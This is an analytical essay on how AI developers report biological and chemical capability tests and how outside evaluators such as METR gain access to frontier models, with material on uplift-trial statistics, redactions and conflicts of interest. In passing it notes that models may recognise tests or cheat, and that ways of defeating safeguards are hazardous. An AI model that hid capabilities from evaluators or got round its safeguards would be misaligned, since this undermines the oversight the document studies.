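The Frontier Model Forum began by publishing a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations in December 2024, with advice from its member companies and outside specialists in AI and biology. It hoped to build a preliminary consensus on what the different tests were for.

The taxonomy labels each test by method and subject. The method can be a benchmark, a red-team exercise, or a controlled study such as an uplift trial. The subject can be general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, or the ability to carry out steps of the work without a person. The Forum also divided hazardous knowledge by stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release and any effort to worsen the attack's effects on society.

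These labels are useful because a "biology evaluation" could be a quiz on textbook facts or a test of whether a model can solve a problem that stops real experiments. A biologist would draw very different conclusions from the two. The categories overlap, and the Forum lists RAND's attack-planning study under both red-teaming and controlled studies. The taxonomy has no rules for running a test or reporting its results.

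In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* separated information that companies should publish from information they should share only with trusted experts or keep to themselves. Under this scheme, companies keep details secret by default and share them more widely only when they are highly confident that this is safe. In May 2025, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* described an emerging industry consensus on a core capability threshold for biology. Readers still had no agreed list of the information they needed to check whether a company had applied its threshold correctly.

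### STREAM and its 28 criteria

In August 2025, eight researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and elsewhere proposed a list of reporting standards for capability tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. One of them, Luca Righetti, had already written a checklist for analysing companies' reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each extended it separately and then merged their drafts. They asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real reports, which helped the drafters find unclear wording.

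The process behind STREAM was lighter than the one behind CONSORT-AI, whose organisers counted anonymous votes on every item. The 23 experts consulted on STREAM gave advice but did not make the decisions, so outsiders can't tell how many of them supported a particular criterion.

Version 1 applies to benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the developer's interpretation of the results. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting its fuller standard. The information has to be in the developer's report, so a company gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

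One of the most demanding criteria requires a developer to state whether the test could provide strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the scores that would count as such evidence and say whether it chose them before running the test. The drafters give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science graduates score 60 percent. A model that scored lower would probably lack expert-level troubleshooting skill, because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. For the same reason, a higher score would be only minor evidence of danger, and the developer would need to test further.

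A similar criterion requires the developer to say what evidence would have shown its overall conclusion to be wrong, and whether it had registered this interpretation in advance. In the drafters' example, a company tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that novices' performance rises by at least 30 percentage points. The company can change its mind later if it does so openly.

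Developers must also disclose any notable disagreement among their own staff about the results and how they resolved it, or state that there was none. They must state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, because a team with two days may miss something that a team with two weeks would catch. They must also predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways of using it. If they plan to release its weights, they must add a forecast for the next 12 to 24 months.

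Some of these details could help an attacker. A developer can omit them without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. Readers then rely on this "attestation" instead of the company's word alone, though its reliability depends on the body's access to the evidence. STREAM requires a company to have a reason for omitting a detail, whereas the Forum's tiers require a reason for publishing one.

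### Scoring an invented entry

Suppose a developer publishes this summary of a test:

> We tested whether our model could help a novice make a virus by diagnosing failed experiments. Outside virologists wrote 120 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer out of four. The version we later released, with all its safeguards on, averaged 58 percent over five runs (95 percent confidence interval 49 to 67). Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 40 percent. We conclude that the model is below our danger threshold and needs no new safeguards.

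Twenty of the criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. The rest are the criteria on grading written answers and two that apply only when there is no human baseline.

| Group | Score | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 0.5 of 3 | No score that would rule the skill in or out, and no sample question |
| Construction and grading | 2 of 3 | No affiliation for the question writers, and no sign that anyone checked their answers |
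| Elicitation | 1 of 3 | No list of safeguards, no mention of attempts to get around them, and no account of the prompts or tools |
| Model performance | 1.5 of 3 | No reason for reporting only an average, and no results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 1 of 3 | No information on how the developer recruited the virologists, how much time they had or what they could look up |
| Interpretation | 0.5 of 5 | No falsification conditions, forecast, time for review or statement about disagreements |
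| Total | 6.5 of 20 | |

In this entry, the developer concluded that the model was below the threshold even though it outscored the virologists. That could be correct if the questions were much easier than real laboratory problems, but the developer has not said that they were, or what score would have changed its conclusion. If safeguards made the model refuse some questions, 58 percent also understates what it could do for someone who got past them.

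A few more sentences would fix much of this. For instance, the developer could disclose that, before the test, it told a government institute that only a score below 30 percent would rule the skill out. Readers would then know that a score of 58 percent could not support the developer's conclusion, and would look for the other evidence behind it.

### What three companies disclosed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports with STREAM in October 2025. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. All three predate STREAM, so the comparison shows what companies were already disclosing, not how well they complied with the standard.

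They first took the best treatment of each criterion across the three reports. Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were at best partly met, and the remaining 7 were not met by any. (The total is probably 23 because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to others.) A report that combined the best of all three would therefore score only 12 out of 23.

Individual tests did worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation and specific conditions that would falsify the conclusions, which are some of the things an outside expert would need most.

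The three companies also reported different details about their versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

In one case, a missing detail hid a difference between models. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must select every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

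Reed and colleagues had the same difficulty. To show what a human baseline adds, they compared Gemini's results with expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version and Gemini an easier one. They disclosed this in a caption, so a careful reader can discount that comparison.

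All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so they had some interest in finding it useful. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people score most of the tests independently and sending their assessments to the companies before finalising them. They acknowledge that others could reasonably score some items differently.

Later evidence is less direct. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), an August 2026 review, lists reporting standards for eleven kinds of security research but reports finding none for evaluating language models or for threat modelling. This suggests that, a year after STREAM, security researchers had no equivalent that they all knew. It does not show that developers ignore STREAM, because the review's search was not systematic and STREAM does not cover cybersecurity.

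### Standards for uplift trials

STREAM sets no criteria for uplift trials, but an appendix collects advice from people who had run them. Many of these people doubted that planning an attack on paper was a realistic substitute for carrying one out. They also described a trade-off between studying a whole attack pathway and studying one step closely.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at MIT argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety, reported as routinely as benchmark scores. They list nine earlier evaluations in which people used AI to do harmful tasks, or stand-ins for them. Four did not disclose how many people took part, and only OpenAI's 2024 trial released its data.

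They want every trial to have three conditions: people without the AI, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Most uplift trials omit the second. Without it, nobody can tell whether people and the AI achieved something together or whether people simply copied out the AI's answers. The measure they propose is a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

This ratio is 0.94 in RAND's planning study, 1.15 in OpenAI's, and 2.5 in an Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 4. Because it has no units, it can be used to compare tests with different scoring scales, but a high control group score limits how large it can be. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of a worrying effect. The same multiple produced a threshold of 125 percent in one Anthropic trial.

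The opposite problem arises when nobody in the control group succeeds. U is then infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has enabled something new. But if ten people each have a 5 percent chance of success without AI, the chance that none of them succeeds is 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). A single success in the AI group would then be enough to trigger that warning. Reports should therefore give both success rates as well as the ratio.

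Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, at the usual 0.05 significance level. They also want researchers to report results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons, which might have prevented much of the dispute over OpenAI's 2024 trial. Under their proposal, a developer could not claim that its model is safe just because it found no significant difference. It would have to show that the effect lies within limits it set beforehand.

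*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, sets a stricter significance threshold for new claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This reflects a concern that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold would have only about a 50 percent chance at the stricter one.

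The two proposals require similar increases in sample size. The sample a trial needs is proportional to (a + b)², where a depends on the significance level and b on the desired chance of detecting a real effect. For a two-sided test, the customary significance level of 0.05 and 80 percent chance of detection give (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.8. Lowering the significance level to 0.005 raises this to 13.3, and raising the chance of detection to 95 percent instead gives 13.0, so either change requires about 70 percent more participants. Making both changes would require two and a half times the customary number, which few laboratory trials could recruit. A safety team deciding whether to add a filter should probably choose the higher chance of detection, and a researcher announcing a new scientific finding should probably choose the lower significance level.

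The guidelines contain 33 recommendations based on five principles. Researchers should measure the ability they claim to measure, show that the AI caused any difference they find, state which people and settings the result applies to, use sound statistics, and let others check their work. Several recommendations address problems specific to AI, such as companies updating a model partway through a trial and people in the control group secretly using a chatbot.

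For the last principle, the guidelines set out four levels of openness. At the first, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share materials and data, and at the third, an independent party confirms that what they shared is complete and works. The fourth requires others to repeat the analysis, try different analyses and run the study again with new participants. Researchers running trials of dangerous biology may struggle to reach even the second level, since participants' chat logs could contain hazardous information. The secure registries that Vaccaro and colleagues want government institutes to run would help, because approved reviewers could examine plans and results that the public can't see.

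The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. For the Active Site trial, it would produce something like: "Among 153 novices, access to AI over eight weeks changed the share who completed three core laboratory tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points compared with internet access alone (95 percent confidence interval about −10 to +7). Applying this result to trained biologists or newer models requires more evidence." This wording is clumsy but much harder to misread than "AI does not help novices".

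The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. It also discourages researchers from adopting only the convenient parts of the guidelines, because strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another.

### Advice from ten governments

Government testers have been working on a common approach through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and later renamed it.

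UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points the members agreed on. Evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, describe each test separately, report uncertainty, and make their main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should also consider languages other than English, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

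The members left five questions open: which measures evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, how to test a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it, and whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are much like threat models. A test without a risk model makes little sense to a biosecurity analyst, but the network also covers ordinary comparisons of models on public benchmarks, which may not need one.

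The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. One of its main rules, on elicitation, is that testers should divide the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80 percent for improving the prompts, and 20 to 30 percent that they do not look at until the final test. Otherwise, testers who try many prompts and report the best score may have found a prompt that happens to suit those questions.

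Holding back questions prevents a common error, but it makes the results of small tests less precise. If a benchmark has 100 questions and testers hold back 25, a score of 60 percent on those 25 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in each set matters more. For specialist biology tests, whose questions are costly to write, evaluators may have to accept either a wide margin or some risk of inflated scores.

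The document also tells evaluators to check automated marking against human judgement, read transcripts for signs of cheating, and report when a model mentions that it may be in a test. It warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It doesn't settle how to measure this, or whether it is good practice to use versions of a test that need less computing power.

The document does not cover uplift trials, red-teaming, AI agents, specialist assessments, writing new tests or interpreting results. It therefore leaves out most of the evidence that biologists and security engineers find convincing. Ten governments have in effect agreed on how to run the cheapest kind of test, but not on what its results mean. The agreement is still useful because disagreements about interpretation are easier to resolve when both sides trust the score.

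According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), individual members have begun to propose answers to the February questions. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about material such as hazardous test questions and methods of defeating safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators to ask first which results would change a decision, and to start with quick tests. Singapore's institute discusses how to test complete systems. The network plans to turn to AI agents next.

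### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in giving such rules legal force. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way for developers of the most capable models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers can choose another way to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the nine-month drafting. The obligations applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

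*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets standards for the tests as well as the reports. Developers who sign it must show that their evaluations are valid inside and outside the test setting and that others can reproduce them. They must use elicitation at least as good as the state of the art and match it to what likely attackers could do. The Code allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Developers can rarely use that exception, except perhaps for models far weaker than those already on the market, because a model's failure on a test doesn't set an upper limit on what it can do.

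The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), unless the developer has shown that the model is as safe as an existing one or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole, because few organisations are qualified to test for biological dangers.

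In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight developers' reports with the Code's elicitation rule. It notes, for example, that one company varied the computing budget in its cyber tests and reported results from up to five attempts in some weapons-related tests. Such a review can show what a company chose to disclose, but a regulator would need the underlying records to decide whether the elicitation was good enough.

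In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mainly offered advice. Its AI centre, CAISI, sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The international network's document draws heavily on this guide and covers much the same ground. The guide's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. A companion publication, AI 800-3, describes statistical methods, tested on 22 models, that often estimate the uncertainty in a benchmark score more precisely. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

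Some American states have gone further. California's SB 53 finds that voluntary reporting has been inconsistent and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", in a passage quoted by *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the US think tank IAPS, explains that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to report on the risks of models they use internally. It proposes a single report format that would satisfy all three. Companies may adopt the format mainly to reduce paperwork, and could end up with a common standard as a result.

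### Can good reporting dignify a bad test?

A developer could run a quiz on textbook biology, report every detail and get full marks under STREAM. STREAM acknowledges that a report can comply even if its tests are "highly flawed", and warns against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Many readers will miss that warning. A chart showing every criterion satisfied looks like a certificate, and a company's marketers would have good reason to present it as one.

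Under the criteria, a developer can get full credit for the item on ruling a capability in or out by stating that the test is not central to its safety assessment. That is sensible for a minor test, but a developer could say it about every test in the report. It would then have to explain what its overall conclusion rested on, which is a separate criterion, and could lose points there. A checklist also can't detect false answers. The drafters cite Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and a company willing to do that could also give false answers on a checklist.

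The best reply is that critics can expose a weak test only if they know how it worked. A biologist who saw a sample question from the textbook quiz would see at once that it had little to do with making a weapon. Ho and Berg could not judge Anthropic's planning trial in 2025 in the same way, because the company had not published the range of possible scores. Full reporting would have either answered their objection or confirmed it.

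This reply depends on someone competent reading the report and having the power to act on it. A medical journal can reject a paper with an incomplete checklist, but an AI company can publish on its own website without an editor's approval. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* similarly argues that in security research, a checklist an author may never have read is weaker than a standard that reviewers expect. EU regulators could eventually act as reviewers for AI, but they would need biologists, chemists and security engineers to judge whether a fully reported test was worth running.

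## Access for outside evaluators, 2025 to 2026

Even when a report on a capability test is complete, readers have to trust that the developer ran the test as described. Checking requires access to the model and the company's records, and at the start of 2026 few outsiders had much of either. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often had days rather than weeks with a model and could do little more than send it prompts and read its answers. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

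### What an outsider needs to see

The public version of a model is poorly suited to capability tests because its safeguards hide some of what it can do. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. They also want to read the model's reasoning, which can help them tell whether a low score reflects inability or refusal.

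Evaluators need to see the test questions to judge whether the test measures anything dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments gives the example of a "bottleneck assessment" in biology. A specialist would check whether the laboratory questions cover the step most likely to stop an attacker, which nobody can tell from a score.

Good questions don't help if the developer ran the test incorrectly. To find such mistakes, an evaluator has to read the transcripts or repeat the test with the same prompts and marking rules and nearly the same model. The Forum reports that repeating a test often reveals subtle but important problems, such as a model whose answers change with the wording of the prompt.

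The company's internal results also matter, especially any that conflict with what it published. Companies sometimes offer a statement instead of sharing these results. In one case cited by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. STREAM's attestation rule instead has an independent body vouch for the company's evidence.

More technical access makes the measurements more precise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees only its answers would need about 370 runs to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. If the model answers immediately, an evaluator who can see its log-probabilities, which show how likely it was to choose each possible word, can get the figure from one run. If the model reasons first, the evaluator still needs repeated runs. Evaluators who can train the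 model further may also find abilities that prompting missed.

### Hazards and trade secrets

All of this material is risky to share. Transcripts of a model without safeguards explaining a dangerous procedure are information hazards, as are lists of prompts that defeat a model's filters. Other material is commercially valuable. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work with several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

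METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026), and its staff discuss the most sensitive projects only by codename. Hackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

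Charnock and colleagues think existing precautions can deal with most of these risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, record what they open, and let them read the most sensitive documents only on site.

Hiding a way around a filter protects the public, while hiding a training method mainly protects the developer's lead over its competitors. The developer usually decides which of these reasons for secrecy applies, and a reader who can't see the material can't check that decision.

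### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts, answers and reasoning, with a helpful-only version and filters on or off | Also log-probabilities, filter responses and further training on the evaluator's data | Also the model's internal calculations and the filters themselves |
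| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Cases where the release decision depends on the results |

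They match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They interpret AL1 as the minimum that a company following the Code must provide. AL1 still requires far more time than the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because they think it poses little security risk, which existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle. They also call it the state of the art, since companies had already granted most of its elements to someone. However, their examples come from separate projects, some from 2022 and 2023. These examples show that each kind of access is possible, but not that a company would grant them all at once just before a release. AL3 is more experimental, because outside evaluators had not yet tried full access to the internal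 workings of a closed model.

The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It defines an audit as a review in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices.

They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They recommend that the leading companies aim for AAL-2 in the near term. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine risks across the whole company, including those from models that only its staff use. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, so for now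 every audit has to assume some honesty on the company's part.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA that the six staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

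METR had much less access in an evaluation it published six weeks earlier. It had ten working days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview (METR, 2026). Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A long delay could make a finding much less useful, since companies often replace their models within months.

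None of these four specialises in biology or chemistry. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. AI specialists have therefore had the most access, although many of the disputed claims are about laboratory work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, raised a similar concern, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

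Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

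The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not show which account is right. An employee could break a legitimate confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator useful information. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its staff may now be more cautious with outsiders unless they know exactly what they are allowed to share.

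### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its first big assessment from inside Anthropic, METR asked whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Developers treat this as a dangerous capability because faster research could produce other dangerous abilities before anyone has built safeguards against them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly half a year of work for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

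METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence includes scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, so a doubled pace would have been only about 1.2 times the old one without AI's contribution.

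Readers can debate the benchmark figures but can't see most of the other important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

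METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions more serious, because other experts need to see the evidence before they can disagree with an evaluator's interpretation. A summary from a trusted evaluator might be enough if the evidence clearly pointed one way.

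The redactions also seem broader than the October announcement suggested. METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this assessment. The work began two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. Redaction was a smaller problem in METR's pilot study of four companies earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

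The access still revealed information that outsiders could not have learned from public documents. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

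The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and expected the company to revise the public version.

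The assessment therefore gives readers good reason to doubt Anthropic's public wording, but little means of checking METR's own estimate.

### What evaluators should withhold

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's federal innovation and industry department (ISED), takes a different approach to confidential evidence. It recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets enough detail to understand a result but not enough to help anyone misuse it. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including weaknesses they should fix.

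ISED lists three kinds of material to withhold from the public: hazardous test questions, methods of defeating safeguards, and questions that future models might memorise. Evaluators who withhold questions should still explain how they wrote and checked them, and could add harmless invented examples. A biologist could learn a good deal about the test's quality from the explanation and examples.

ISED's list does not include trade secrets. ISED is writing about evaluations in general, not a company's research records, so it may not have considered them. Still, the list does not support the reason Anthropic gave for its November redactions. Anthropic could reply that information that speeds up other developers is itself dangerous, which may be true, but a company that only wanted to stay ahead would say the same thing.

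The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leaves more to developers' discretion. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders. It gives commercially sensitive information as one reason why exact replication may be impossible. It also notes, fairly, that few outside organisations can do this work. But a developer that controls the depth of an assessment can limit it when the results might be unwelcome.

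Anthropic's October policy is closer to Canada's than the Forum's is, because Anthropic accepts that someone outside the company should see what the public can't. Anthropic's policy and Canada's differ mainly in how many outsiders see it. If government scientists could also read the redacted evidence and say whether they agreed with METR, readers would have a second opinion and competitors would learn very little.

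### Money, friendships and shared authors

Canada also wants evaluators to declare their ties to developers. METR does this in some detail and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It relies on donations, though it accepts model access and free computing from the companies it assesses. It takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), and Anthropic does not pay it for the embedded work. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to depend on any developer's money.

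METR depends on the cooperation of the AI companies it evaluates. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw.

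METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports makes it hard to argue that METR is a formality. The objection about authority remains, because an evaluator that could lose its access may soften its conclusions even if nobody threatens it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and an official body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

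The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, paid part of the novice trial's cost and had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication. Developers stood to benefit from a finding that AI gave novices little help, and the main result showed no significant difference. Preregistration and blind scoring left little room for a funder to influence the analysis. They offer less protection against bias in the design, and the difficulty of the tasks largely determined what the trial could detect. But the organisers had expected far more people to finish, so they seem to have misjudged the difficulty rather than set it to favour a funder.

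A few people and organisations also appear repeatedly in the biological evidence. Righetti was a senior author of the trial, helped write STREAM, scored companies' reports against it, and built a risk model that used expert forecasts. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare models with teams of virologists, and supplied authors for STREAM. It now tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

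The proposals for outside access overlap too. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood are authors of both January papers, and Charnock and colleagues thank four more authors of the audit paper for comments. Six of the audit paper's 48 authors worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose. (Brundage and colleagues state that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim.)

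One explanation is that the field needs people who understand both biology and AI testing, which Collins and Evans would call interactional expertise, and few such people exist. They have also published results they did not expect. Righetti had assumed a large gain from AI in the earlier risk model, then helped run a trial that found no significant benefit for novices. SecureBio's researchers publicly disputed the usual interpretation of that trial. The people involved also hold different views of the danger. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the sceptical 2024 review with Peppin, also co-wrote the audit paper.

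A less flattering explanation is that a small circle writes the standards, applies them and then cites the results as accepted practice. In at least one example, Charnock and colleagues cite STREAM and Reed and colleagues' comparison of company reports to support their description of "the state of the art", a phrase that helps define what the EU Code requires. Tom Reed worked on both and also commented on Charnock and colleagues' access paper. In that comparison, however, companies' reports omitted much of the information STREAM requires. STREAM showed what companies could disclose, which is weaker evidence of what the best of them already do.

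The first explanation of how this work came about seems closer to the truth, and nothing in the author lists suggests bad faith. But honest people who work together can overlook the same error, as the radiation modellers did when their best codes relied on the same formula. Climate scientists eventually opened their archive to anyone looking for such errors. Much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities has to stay secret, so it matters more who may examine it. METR's November assessment gives readers one small organisation's interpretation of ambiguous evidence, and they cannot know whether a different team would have reached the same estimate.
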